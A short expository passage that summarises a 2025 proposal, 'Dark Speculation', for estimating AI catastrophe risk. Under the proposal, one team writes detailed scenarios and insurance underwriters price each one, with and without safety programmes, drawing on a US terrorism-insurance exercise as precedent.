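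Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that AI forecasters have a problem even before they estimate probabilities, because nobody can list the disasters that need them. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

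Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to include causes and possible mitigation. An underwriter could then ask at which step a safety programme would have stopped the disaster, and price the scenario with and without the programme. Forecasters would have something more definite to disagree about than "the risk if governments cut safety work". The total across scenarios would still leave out disasters nobody had imagined, including any that the programme's own researchers would have been the first to discover.
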